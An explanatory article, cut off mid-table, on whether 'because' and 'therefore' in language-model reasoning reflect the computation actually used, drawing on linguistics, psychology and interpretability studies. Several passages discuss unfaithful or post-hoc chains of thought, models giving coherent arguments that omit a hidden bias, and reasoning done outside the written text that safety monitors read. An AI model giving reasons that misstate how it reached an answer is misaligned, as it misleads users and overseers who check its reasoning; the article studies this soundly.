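# Do "because" and "therefore" in AI reasoning reflect what the model actually used?

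## What does a model claim when it writes "because"?

A causal connective, such as "because", "since", "so" or "therefore", marks one statement as the reason for another or as its result. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these words constantly, especially when they write out their reasoning before an answer. Users read that reasoning to check the answer, and safety researchers read it for signs of planned misbehaviour. Both tend to take "therefore" as a record that the model derived the second statement from the first. The wording alone cannot show that this happened, because that depends on the computation that produced the text.

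### From one token to the next

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and starts again with the longer text. *CausalFlip* (2026), which introduces a test of causal judgement for language models, expresses the probability of a whole output z, given a prompt x, as a product:

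p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) × …

The probability of each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it, not on any that come later. The model produces the word "because" in the same way as any other word, as a likely continuation at that point.

The formula doesn't describe how the model computes each factor. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent features of the text, and a mechanism called attention lets the computation at one position use activations from earlier positions. When a model is about to write "so", it can therefore use the prompt, the text so far, and activations that never appear in writing.

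A model can leave only a limited amount of its reasoning unwritten. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) points out that information within a transformer flows only from lower layers to higher ones. A result formed in the upper layers can return to the lower ones only if the model writes it down as a token. Long sequences of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, which serves as working memory, but short sequences need not. Training also encourages models to compute ahead. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) cites several studies in which models stored information for tokens several positions later. On an easy sum, the activations may hold the result before the model writes any explanation.

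Newer designs can let a model do more reasoning without writing it down. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which means it runs the same layers several times before it emits a token. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), says Google researchers found in 2025 that k layers looped L times perform nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on many reasoning tasks. In the same report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replies that the company's most advanced models, including Astra, compute at most about twice as deeply as GPT-4, which would mean that the unwritten computation is still limited, though the limit is higher.

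### Chains of thought and reasoning models

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022). They put a few worked examples into the prompt and found that large models then wrote out their own steps and solved many more word problems. They called these steps "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully accounting for the computations behind an answer remained an open question. In one control experiment, the model gave its answer before its reasoning and did about as well as with no reasoning at all. This is expected from the product formula, since tokens that come after the answer cannot contribute to it.

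A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two relevant stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large body of mostly human material. In reinforcement learning, developers reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones; for mathematics and code, they can check the answers. Korbak and colleagues explain that this second stage typically rewards the final answer and shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to that answer. The model therefore picks up the habits of human prose in pre-training, including where "because" belongs, and reinforcement learning favours chains that lead to correct answers. Neither stage specifically rewards the model for using "because" to correctly name what it used.

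Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes reasoning models as ones that "show their working". The phrase comes from the classroom, where a pupil's working is supposed to show how they reached the answer, though a teacher may suspect that it doesn't.

### Three claims in one connective

One of the problems used by Wei and colleagues concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. A chain of thought for it might run:

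1. The cafeteria started with 23 apples.
2. Only 3 remained after lunch, because the cooks used 20.
3. The cafeteria then bought 6 more, so it has 3 + 6 = 9.
4. The answer is 9.

The "because" in step 2 can be a claim about the world, that the cooks' use of 20 apples brought the stock down to 3. It can also be a claim about support, that anyone who grants that there were 23 apples and that the cooks used 20 has good reason to accept that 3 remained. The two claims often occur together, but not always. In "the cooks must have used 20, because only 3 of the 23 remain", the second clause supports the first, though the leftover apples did not cause the cooks to use the others. Linguists classify causal relations partly by this distinction.

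The remaining claim is that the model used the 20 to arrive at "3". It is the only one of the three about the model's own process, and a reader cannot check it using facts about the cafeteria or the rules of subtraction. It can be false even when the other two are true.

Philosophers have studied the same gap in people, using the term "epistemic basing relation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which a person holds it, as opposed to a good reason the person merely has. Most accounts treat this relation as causal. Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes a dispositional alternative, on which a belief rests on a reason if the believer would tend to revise or give up the belief on losing the reason. Researchers can apply this idea to a language model, without deciding whether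 it has beliefs, by removing the reason and checking whether the model still reaches the same conclusion.

Word order makes the experiment harder for "because" than for "so". In step 3 the reason comes before the result, but in step 2 the model writes "3" before the clause about the cooks, so that clause cannot have helped to produce the "3". The same fact in the prompt, or a trace of it in the activations, may have helped. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that dependencies in generated text run only from left to right, whereas in polished human writing they often run backwards. A "because" that follows its conclusion can still be a true report, but only of something that came earlier.

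### Dependence in the text and dependence in the model

A step depends semantically on an earlier step if it would not follow without that earlier step. Readers judge this from the meaning of the text. Step 3 depends semantically on step 2 because without the 3 leftover apples there is nothing to add to the 6.

Model dependence holds when changing an earlier step, the input or an internal state changes what the model goes on to write. If the prompt is changed so that the cooks use 15 apples, and the model now writes that 8 remained and the answer is 14, then its output depended on that number. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) defines dependence between steps similarly, by deleting one earlier step, keeping the others, and letting the model write the later step again. The formal measures differ in detail, but they all involve changing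 something and checking the effect on what the model writes.

The step a statement appears to rely on can be very different from the one that influenced it. In one of Levy and colleagues' examples, a model working on a problem about a runner's 60-metre sprints writes that each sprint is 60 metres. A reader would trace this to the earlier step that gives the distance. Deleting that step made no difference, but deleting the remark "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" led the model to write something else.

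Faithfulness is the agreement between the dependencies a text presents and the model's actual dependencies. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They concluded that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. They also argued for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies, so a determined critic will always find some input on which it departs from the model's process, and calling it unfaithful for that reason reveals little about it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that researchers still measure faithfulness with proxies that make different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary by task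 and model.

### When validity and use come apart

In the ordinary case, the link is valid and the model used it. The apple trace would be an example if changing the numbers in the prompt changed the "3" and the "9" as arithmetic requires.

Now suppose that the model met this widely copied problem in training and retrieves the answer, 9, from memory. It may write exactly the same trace, with every step correct, yet it would still answer 9 if the cafeteria bought 7 apples. The link is valid, but the model did not use it. Text like this, written after the answer is already settled inside the model, is post-hoc reasoning. Similarly, Bondy and Carter observe in *Well-Founded Belief* that people often have good reasons for a belief but hold it for bad ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the philosopher Keith Lehrer's example of a superstitious lawyer who believes a client is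 innocent of murder because of a reading of the cards. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that does show the client's innocence, and understands it, but is still convinced only by the cards. Lehrer thought that the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge; Alvin Goldman disagreed. Either way, a court that heard only the argument would be wrong about why the lawyer believed the client was innocent.

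A model's stated reasoning can be wrong and still accurately report how it reached its answer. If the model writes "the cafeteria bought 6 more, so it has 23 + 6 = 29", it has failed to subtract what was used for lunch, but it may well have got 29 by adding those two numbers. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) defends a similar point about inference in general, that someone who wrongly takes one belief to support another has still inferred, much as someone who sees a straight stick as bent is still seeing. An error in a chain of thought is therefore not evidence that it is unfaithful. A faithful record of the mistake is also more useful to someone debugging the model than a correct argument that the model didn't use.

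An influence that the text never mentions is the hardest for a reader to detect. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports an example that needs no trick in the prompt. When models were asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, they sometimes answered yes to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. A reader who saw only one of the two answers would have had no reason to be suspicious. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models were leaning towards "yes" or "no" and that their arguments left this out. The rate of such cases was as high as 13% for one production model of that period, and 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched on.

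Some philosophers go further and doubt that models ever base their outputs on reasons. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) argues that model outputs systematically lack proper basing, because models can act correctly while giving faulty explanations and can give sound explanations without acting on them. Such cases show that the connection between explanation and action is unreliable, but not that it is missing from every step of reasoning, so the apple trace has to be tested on its own.

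### Reports or habits of prose

Two hypotheses about connectives follow from this background. The report hypothesis is that models tend to write "so" and "because" where their computation used one statement to reach the other. The habit hypothesis is that they write these words where a human author would, and may have reached the conclusion another way.

The limits of the transformer support the report hypothesis. A model has to use some of what it writes to solve hard problems, and Korbak and colleagues expect pre-training to leave it using words much as people do. They add that other relevant reasoning may not appear in the text. *CausalFlip* argues for the habit hypothesis from the product formula, in which each step's probability is conditional on the question and the earlier steps. It concludes that a chain of thought rests on correlation and does not follow the underlying causal structure.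 That conclusion does not follow from the formula, which specifies what each token may depend on but not how. A network that subtracts 20 from 23 and a network that has memorised "3" both fit it.

The hypotheses predict different results when an experimenter removes or alters a stated reason. If the connectives are reports, the conclusion should change, or at least become less likely, in the direction that the reason implies. Removing a step that the text does not present as a reason should matter less. If the connectives are habits, the conclusion should often survive, perhaps with a new "because" and a different reason. Since faithfulness comes in degrees, probably only some of the links will pass this test, and the proportion may differ between easy and hard problems.

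Deleting a step to see whether the answer changes can mislead in two ways. First, the answer may stay the same even though the model used the step. If the experimenter deletes step 2 of the apple trace but keeps the prompt, the model can redo the subtraction from the prompt and still reach 9, even if it relied on step 2 the first time. Philosophers call this overdetermination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a table that has four legs at the corners and a fifth in the middle. The table stands without the fifth leg, though that leg could have held it up alone. Second, the answer may change even though the deleted text wasn't a reason for it. In Alvin Plantinga's example, a man sees Sylvia, is so rattled that he spills tea on his leg, and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her helped cause the belief but wasn't his reason for it. Similarly, the "let me break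 this down" remark in the sprint problem may have changed the text that followed without supplying a premise.

Levy and colleagues also could not test the step immediately before the target, because if a model's latest step is removed, the model will simply write it again. This leaves a gap where connectives are most common, since "so" very often joins adjacent steps.

### Words that steer

A connective can affect what the model writes next even if it doesn't reflect what the model did earlier. Once "because" is in the text, it is part of the input for every later token. The model is likely to continue "only 3 remained, because" with a reason and "only 3 remained, but" with a contrast or complication, and the rest of the solution may change as a result. *Where Reasoning Breaks* (2026) reports an experiment on logic puzzles in which swapping a single connective for a random alternative turned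 41.1% of the originally correct solutions into incorrect ones.

Connectives could steer a model's later reasoning under either hypothesis. Even if the model writes "because" purely out of habit, the word can lead it to produce a justification, which it may then use in later steps. So evidence that connectives affect a model's accuracy does not by itself show that they describe how the model reached the statements they join.

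## What do causal connectives mark in human writing?

Language models learn to use "because" and "so" from human writing, and those examples are accurate if people use the words only where one thought led them to another. Linguists have labelled tens of thousands of links between clauses by hand, which gives good evidence of what the words mark in print. Psychologists have studied whether people correctly name what influenced them when they explain themselves.

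### Labelling the links in a newspaper

The Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB) is a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators have labelled discourse relations, such as cause, contrast or condition, between two stretches of text. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 2.0 Annotation Manual* (Prasad, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2007) sets out the method for the second version, which has 40,600 labelled items from 2,159 articles. *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0* (Prasad, Webber and colleagues, 2019) has about 53,600 items.

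An annotator first marks a connective and the two stretches of text it joins, called its arguments. Arg2 is the clause that the connective grammatically belongs to, and Arg1 is the other, regardless of their order. In a sentence describing computers as "easier to operate, so customers require less assistance", Arg2 is the clause about customers. Each argument includes only as much text as a reader needs to interpret the relation. The annotator then chooses a sense label from a hierarchy of up to three levels, which for this example are contingency, cause, and result. Annotators who can't decide on the finest level may stop at a broader one, and they may give a connective two labels if both readings hold.

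Many neighbouring sentences have no connective between them. In these cases, the annotator infers the relation and supplies the connective that best expresses it, which Prasad and colleagues call an implicit connective. In one article, the sentence "Mrs Yeargin is lying" comes just before a report that earlier students said she had given them similar help, and the annotator supplied "because" between the two. If the text already expresses the relation in other words, such as "the most likely reason for this disparity", the annotator marks that phrase instead. Some neighbouring sentences are linked only by mentioning the same person or thing, and a few have no relation that an annotator can find.

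These labels record how a careful reader understands the finished text. Nobody asked the journalists how they reached their conclusions, so a "reason" label is not evidence that the writer relied on that reason.

### The causal senses

In the two basic causal senses, Arg2 is either the cause ("reason"), as it usually is after "because", or the effect ("result"), as it usually is after "so". The second version of the PDTB also has a "justification" label for cases like Mrs Yeargin's, where Arg2 supports a claim but did not cause the situation the claim describes.

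Prasad, Webber and Lee (2018), in *Discourse Annotation in the PDTB*, explain that the third version replaces this label with two features, one for implicit beliefs and one for speech acts such as asking or advising. For example, extending a deadline once doesn't cause another extension, but it gives the writer grounds to believe that another is possible. The features belong to an argument, not to the relation.

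The table gives an example of each sense. Most are shortened from the corpus, with brackets around connectives that annotators supplied. The last example is made up.

| Sense | What Arg2 provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The cause of the situation in Arg1 | There was some profit-taking, because prices for precious metals had risen. |
| Result | The effect of the situation in Arg1 | The machines are easier to operate, so customers require less assistance. |
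| Reason + belief | Grounds for a belief implied by Arg1 | What's wrong with asking for more money? (because) Money is necessary. |
| Result + belief | A belief that Arg1 gives grounds for | That deadline has been extended once (so) and could be extended again. |
| Reason + speech act | The reason for saying or asking Arg1 | "What sector is stepping forward?" (because) "I draw a blank." |
| Result + speech act | Something said or asked on account of Arg1 | The kettle has just boiled, so would you like some tea? |

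Prasad and colleagues' manual for the second version also gives counts for each connective:

| Connective | Written by the journalists | Labels when written | Supplied by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| because | 858 | 854 reason, 2 justification, 2 other | 1,887 |
| so | 263 | 262 result, 1 reason | 801 |
| since | 184 | 94 reason, 10 reason and time, 80 time only | 213 |
| therefore | 26 | 26 result | 114 |

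Annotators supplied "because" more than twice as often as the journalists wrote it. When the journalists wrote it, they were nearly always giving the cause of an event or action. The annotators judged that only two uses purely justified a claim. In step-by-step solutions to problems, by contrast, connectives mostly introduce conclusions. Financial news is therefore a poor guide to how often "because" and "therefore" mark arguments in the textbooks, proofs and forum answers that models also learn from.

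Rhetorical Structure Theory, which William Mann and Sandra Thompson developed in the 1980s, describes the structure of a whole text. Suppose a notice reads: "The bridge is closed. Engineers found cracks in two piers. Drivers should take the tunnel." An analyst might first join the closure to the cracks that caused it, then treat the pair as a single unit that gives drivers a reason to take the tunnel. Repeating this step produces a tree that covers the entire text. Carlson and Marcu's *Discourse Tagging Reference Manual* describes a corpus of 385 documents analysed in this framework. The PDTB does not build such a tree, as Webber, Prasad and Lee explain in *Ambiguity in Explicit Discourse Connectives*.

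Rhetorical Structure Theory also defines many of its relations by the effect the writer intends to have on the reader. For instance, one passage is "evidence" for another if the writer includes it to make the reader more inclined to believe the other. Under that definition, a writer can present evidence that played no part in forming their own opinion.

### Three uses of "because"

The linguist Eve Sweetser distinguished three uses of "because" in *From Etymology to Pragmatics* (1990), with these examples:

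- **Content:** "John came back because he loved her." His love caused his return.
- **Epistemic:** "John loved her, because he came back." His return is the speaker's evidence that he loved her.
- **Speech act:** "What are you doing tonight, because there's a good movie on." The film is the speaker's reason for asking.

Rephrasing a sentence with "it was because" can help identify the use. "It was because he loved her that he came back" means much the same as the content example. "It was because he came back that he loved her" means something different from the epistemic example, since it makes his return the cause of his love.

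Sweetser treated the epistemic use as causal too. In her example, the speaker's knowledge that John came back causes the speaker to conclude that he loved her. Taken literally, an epistemic "because" is a claim about the speaker's own reasoning, and readers of a model's text cannot check that claim. The PDTB's justification label requires only that Arg2 support the claim in Arg1, whether or not the writer relied on Arg2.

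In a mathematical chain of thought, connectives tend to be epistemic. For example, "So the answer is 9" presents a conclusion drawn from 3 + 6, rather than the effect of an event in the world.

### Languages that use different words

English uses "because" for all three purposes, but some other languages tend to use different words for them. Dutch speakers tend to use "daardoor" for an unintended effect (it grew warmer, and the snow melted), "daarom" for a deliberate action (I was tired, and I went home) and "dus" for a conclusion (the lights are off, and they must be out). When the reason comes second, "omdat" typically introduces a cause or motive and "want" typically supports a claim. German has a partly similar contrast between "weil" and "denn", and French between "parce que" and "car". These are all tendencies with many exceptions.

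Ted Sanders and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of subjectivity. A causal relation is objective if it holds between events in the world, and subjective if it depends on the reasoning of the writer or a character in the text. Melting snow is at the objective end, and a conclusion about who is at home is at the subjective end. Deliberate actions fall in between because they are events in the world that result from someone's decision.

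In eye-tracking experiments published in 2013, Anneloes Canestrelli, Pim Mak and Sanders found that Dutch readers read the words just after "want" more slowly than those just after "omdat", before they had read enough of the clause to know what the reason was. The researchers concluded that "want" leads readers to treat the preceding clause as somebody's opinion. A Dutch writer's choice of word thus gives readers information that English readers have to work out from context. But "want" only presents the claim as reasoned, and a writer could use it for an argument they thought of after reaching their conclusion.

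### Missing, ambiguous and persuasive connectives

Most causal relations in the PDTB are not marked by a written connective such as "because" or "so". In *Implicitness of Discourse Relations* (2012), Asr and Demberg found that 65% of causal relations lacked a connective, compared with 46% of all relations and 15% of concessions, the kind that "although" marks. Among causal relations, 69% of results (1,704 of 2,456) and 62% of reasons (2,467 of 3,955) lacked one. *Tendency for Causality in Implicit Discourse Relations* reports a figure of 86% for justifications, which are much rarer in the corpus. Writers thus seem especially likely to omit the connective when they give grounds for a claim.

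Asr and Demberg's explanation is that writers leave out words that readers can predict. Sanders proposed in 2005 that experienced readers assume a causal link between neighbouring sentences unless something suggests otherwise, which would make "because" easy to omit. One of Asr and Demberg's tests did not fit this explanation. Readers tend to expect a reason after verbs such as "scold" and "adore", so writers should omit the connective more often there. But they omitted it slightly less often, for 61% of reasons after such verbs compared with 65% of other reasons.

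The 65% figure may also be too high. If readers assume causes by default, annotators probably do too, and will sometimes supply "because" where the journalist only meant to add another fact. The pattern still matters for language models. Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse*, point out that writers often omit the mechanism connecting a cause to its effect, which leaves gaps in the causal knowledge models can learn from text.

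Some connectives are ambiguous. Webber and colleagues contrast "over 100 mergers since the most recent wave of friendly takeovers ended", where "since" marks time, with "a far safer deal since the company has a healthier cash flow", where it gives a reason. In LDC's *Sample annotation of explicit relations*, a speaker recalls no disorder in currency markets since the adoption of certain guidelines in 1974, and the annotators labelled this "since" as both temporal and causal.

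Words that aren't causal connectives can also carry causal meaning. Among 3,000 uses of "and" in the second version of the PDTB, annotators labeled 38 as "result" and another 138 as both "result" and "conjunction". By contrast, "because", "so" and "therefore" almost always mark a causal relation of some kind in this corpus, so their ambiguity is a small problem, much smaller than their omission.

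A writer can also lead readers to infer a causal link by adding a single connective. Asr and Demberg describe an experiment by Millis, Golding and Barker (1995), who gave people pairs of sentences with no obvious causal relation, either separate or joined by "because", "and" or "after". When the experimenters then asked a "why?" question, people reliably gave causal answers only if they had seen "because". This is evidence against the idea that readers assume causes by default.

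Writers have good reason to choose connectives for the reader's benefit rather than to record their own thinking. A mathematician may come to believe a theorem after trying examples, find a proof by working backwards from the result, and then publish it in the opposite order with a "therefore" at each step. The published order makes it easier for readers to check whether each step supports the next.

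### How well people report what influenced them

When people use "because" to explain their own choices, they claim to describe what moved them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind such choices. In their best-known experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, they mentioned qualities of the stockings such as the knit. None mentioned position, and when the interviewer suggested that it had mattered, nearly all denied it.

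Nisbett and Wilson cite an experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier in which participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. One solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. If a participant was stuck, Maier would walk past and casually set a cord swinging. Participants typically found the solution within 45 seconds of this hint, but fewer than a third said it had helped.

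Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed experiments that measured both people's behaviour and what they said about their feelings. In one, experimenters gave participants painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to go through it again, giving some a good reason for continuing and others a weak one. Those given the weak reason reacted less to the shocks and learned faster, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad, but they did not report significantly less pain. In most of the studies reviewed, the experiment changed people's behaviour without a significant difference in what they said. Nisbett and Wilson asked the investigators how closely the two measures were correlated. Only three still had the data, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero.

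People can even be unaware that they have changed their minds. Bem and McConnell (1970) had people write essays against their own views, in conditions that tend to shift the writer's opinion towards the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the participants whose opinions had shifted gave their new opinion as the old one.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by judging what would plausibly cause a person to respond as they did. The knit of a stocking is a plausible reason to prefer it, but its place in the row is not. Their account predicts that people will be right when the real influence is plausible and wrong when it isn't. This matters for the hypothesis that models write "because" out of habit, since human text is full of self-explanations. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, a model that imitated these explanations perfectly would learn which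 reasons people find plausible, without learning to identify the real ones.

An early reply to their conclusion, in the same journal, objected that they had not defined the processes people supposedly could not report, and that some of the supporting experiments used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of these experiments found clear signs that participants did have access to what had influenced them. The reply recommended studying when people have such access rather than whether they have it. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptical readings of the stocking experiment mistake what the shoppers could introspect. For example, a shopper might truthfully report choosing a pair because the knit seemed finer, and be unaware only that the pair's position had made the knit seem finer.

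The experiments also mostly involve influences that people had no reason to notice, such as position in a row or a casual movement of a cord. They do not show that someone who writes down 3, adds 6 and gets 9 is mistaken about having used the 3. Psychologists who ask people to think aloud while solving problems have argued that these reports are more trustworthy than later explanations, because people are voicing what they are attending to at the time. A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in its timing, while a self-explanation, generated after the model's answer, is closer to the shopper's account of the stockings. This difference is a reason to test the two kinds of text separately, although the similar timing doesn't guarantee that a chain of thought is as accurate as thinking aloud.

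### An empty "because"

Listeners sometimes accept a "because" that gives hardly any reason. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz reported an experiment at a university photocopier. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy approached 120 people who were about to use the machine and asked to go first. The experimenter gave no reason, a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"). The researchers counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person. The table shows how many people agreed.

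| Reason given | Small favour | Large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues concluded that people often respond to the familiar form of a request followed by a reason, and consider the reason's content only when more is at stake.

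The effect of the empty reason comes from comparing two small groups, in which 14 of 15 people and 9 of 15 people agreed. In a partial replication, Valerie Folkes (1985) found that the content of the reason mattered even for small favours. People were less willing to help if the reason was within the requester's control, such as not wanting to wait, which suggests that they were listening. Langer and colleagues disputed that interpretation. People may also have taken "I have to make copies" as a sign of real need. The safest conclusion is that the form of a reason can sometimes persuade people when agreeing takes little effort. Someone skimming an AI system's answer to a routine question may be persuaded in much the same way.

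## How well do language models handle causal connectives?

In pre-training, a language model learns about "because" only from text that contains the word. It could learn which words tend to occur near "because", or it could learn more generally that the word presents one clause as the reason for another. Ordinary writing makes it hard to tell which the model has learned, since the surrounding words are often enough to predict the connective. Researchers have therefore tested models on sentences without such clues and looked inside the networks for signs of the relation itself.

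### Early models (2020–2021)

The first studies used models that are now far out of date. Ko and Li (2020) tested two versions of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model, in *Assessing Discourse Relations in Language Generation from GPT-2*. They trained one version further on casual conversations and had it write replies. They gave the unmodified version the start of a sentence written by a person, plus a connective, and had it write the rest. Then they blanked out the connective in each finished sentence and asked five people what kind of connective belonged there, if any.

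In 81.5% of cases, the conversational version's connective fitted the relation that most people saw, compared with 74.9% for the unmodified version. Both versions did much better when the relation was obvious. Where all five people agreed, more than 92% of each version's connectives fitted. Where only three agreed, the figures fell to 64.3% and 53.2%.

Most of these sentences used "and" or "but", so the overall figures hide a weakness with causal words. Ko and Li's causal group also includes "if". When the conversational version wrote a word from this group, most annotators saw a relation of that kind in only 30 of 65 cases. In another 23, they thought a word like "and" would fit better. The unmodified version did better, with most annotators seeing a relation of that kind in 75 of 121 cases.

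Some of the errors may occur because GPT-2 writes left to right, so the connective is already in place when it writes the second clause. When Ko and Li had a separate model read both clauses and choose a new connective, agreement with the annotators rose from 74.9% to 80.4% for unmodified GPT-2.

In *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*, Pandia, Cong and Ettinger (2021) tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which fill in a blank using the text on both sides of it. They removed the connectives from 17,476 passages of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a newspaper corpus, and had each model choose among 66 words. The larger RoBERTa model did best, choosing the original word 66% of the time. Its accuracy was 34% on words such as "so" and "therefore", compared with 79% on words such as "and". When the BERT and RoBERTa models were wrong, they had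 very often chosen "and", which is a safe guess in many contexts.

The second test used pairs of short passages with almost the same wording. In one pair, Mr Brown wants new glasses and new shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. The final sentence starts with a blank, and the right word is "therefore" if he then goes to the optician and "however" if he goes to the shoe shop. A model passed only if it chose the right kind of word in both versions. Most models passed between 0% and 10% of the 30 pairs, and the best passed 30%. Guessing would pass about 25%, but most models did worse because they usually chose the same kind of word for both versions. Their better scores on newspaper text must therefore have come largely from other clues.

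### Later models and made-up words

*WUGNECTIVES* (Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues, 2025) reverses the task by supplying the connective and testing what a model infers from it about made-up things. For example, "Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes" implies that wugs are leafy vegetables. With "although" instead of "because", the sentence implies that they aren't. Since wugs don't exist, a model cannot answer from prior knowledge about them. The test has 8,880 two-choice questions covering 41 connectives, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

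Of 17 open models tested, with up to 14 billion parameters, 13 scored at least five percentage points above chance on causal connectives, both when the connective introduced a reason and when it introduced a result. On concessions, such as sentences with "although", all 17 scored at about chance. Larger models were generally no better than smaller ones, and the models did not do significantly better on connectives that are more common in web text.

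The causal scores may overstate the models' ability. In the "because" sentences, a model could ignore the connective and answer yes whenever it saw "love" and no whenever it saw "hate". This shortcut gives the wrong answer in the "although" sentences, so a model that always followed it would score near zero on them. The models scored around 50%, so they weren't consistently using either the shortcut or "although". A modest score on "because" could come from using the shortcut sometimes and the connective at other times. Concessions are also harder for people to process, according to brain-recording studies that Brubaker and colleagues cite.

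Only one model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 trained on reasoning text from the larger DeepSeek R1, scored above 75% on both reasons and results. It still failed on concessions. This model wrote out its reasoning before answering, whereas the researchers took the other models' answers directly from the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Its advantage could come from a better grasp of connectives or from working through the question first.

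A follow-up replaced the made-up things with real ones, such as mangos and kale. Accuracy rose, and larger models did better. A model that already knows mangos are fruit can answer without using the connective. This is a reason to be cautious about any test that uses familiar facts, since a model may appear to understand "because" when it only knows about the subject.

### GPT-5 on real documents

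*DiscoTrack* (Bu, Levine and Zeldes, 2025) tested a much stronger model, GPT-5, on documents in 12 languages. In one task, the model read two passages from a document and chose which of 17 relations held between them. GPT-5 chose the same relation as the human annotators 48% of the time without worked examples in the prompt and 38% with them. In another task, it had to supply the connective that a person would put between two sentences, or report that none would fit. It matched the annotators 12% of the time without examples and 23% with them. For English alone, the figures were 21% and 24%.

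Often several connectives would fit but only one counted as correct, which may partly explain why these scores look so poor for a model that writes fluent prose. Two people who tried 30 English examples of each task beat every model on every task, but they too did worst at supplying connectives, which Bu and colleagues describe as partly subjective. Newer models may score higher.

GPT-5's most common error in choosing relations was labelling "causal" cases as "explanation", which it did 222 times. Bu and colleagues illustrate the difference with "Kim fell because Mary pushed her", where the push caused the fall, and "this hat will fit because I've had the same one before", where owning a similar hat is grounds for a prediction. This is close to Sweetser's distinction between content and epistemic uses of "because". GPT-5 seems to have chosen a relation that fits "because" without reliably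 distinguishing a cause from a justification.

The instructions may have contributed to the confusion. They defined an explanation as giving "a reason, justification, or supporting information", and many people would call Mary's push the reason Kim fell. A model could understand both sentences and still choose the wrong label. The test is therefore stronger evidence that models have trouble applying these categories than that they have trouble understanding the sentences.

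### Finding the relation inside a model

Intervening on a model's internal state can show whether it used the connective or some other clue, which test scores can't do. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two nearly identical texts and copy some of the activations from the first run into the second. If the output then shifts towards the answer for the first text, the copied activations carried information that affected the output.

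Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, applied this method to GPT-2 medium, a model from 2019. They gave the model an opening such as "Bob is hungry", a connective, and two possible endings. After "so" it should choose "he goes to the canteen", and after "but" it should choose "the canteen is closed". Before applying the method, they trained the model on similar examples until it was right about 80% of the time.

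They then ran the "but" version while copying in activations from the "so" version, along chosen connections between the network's components. Their measure was how much of the full model's preference for the canteen trip this restored. About 200 connections, or 0.2% of the total, restored around 90% of the preference on average across 13 discourse relations. Random sets of the same size restored almost none. (Miao and Kan call this measure "faithfulness", but it concerns how well a small part of the network stands in for the whole, not whether an explanation is accurate.)

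Many of these connections also serve relations other than "because". The sets for any two relations shared 80 to 120 of their 200 connections. A set that other researchers had found for a different task, completing "Mary gave a beer to" with "John", also restored about half of the preference. Much of the effect may therefore come from general mechanisms for choosing what comes next. The sets for reasons and results also worked less well than most others, and Miao and Kan suggest that these relations were difficult for the model. They had trained the model on the task beforehand, which may have created some of the structure they found.

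### Swapping "so" and "yet"

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, used newer models that they did not train further, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Each model had to fill a blank with "able" or "unable". To stop the models from simply pairing "so" with "able", the researchers varied the first clause:

| First clause | After "so" | After "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | he was able to pass the exam | he was unable to pass the exam |
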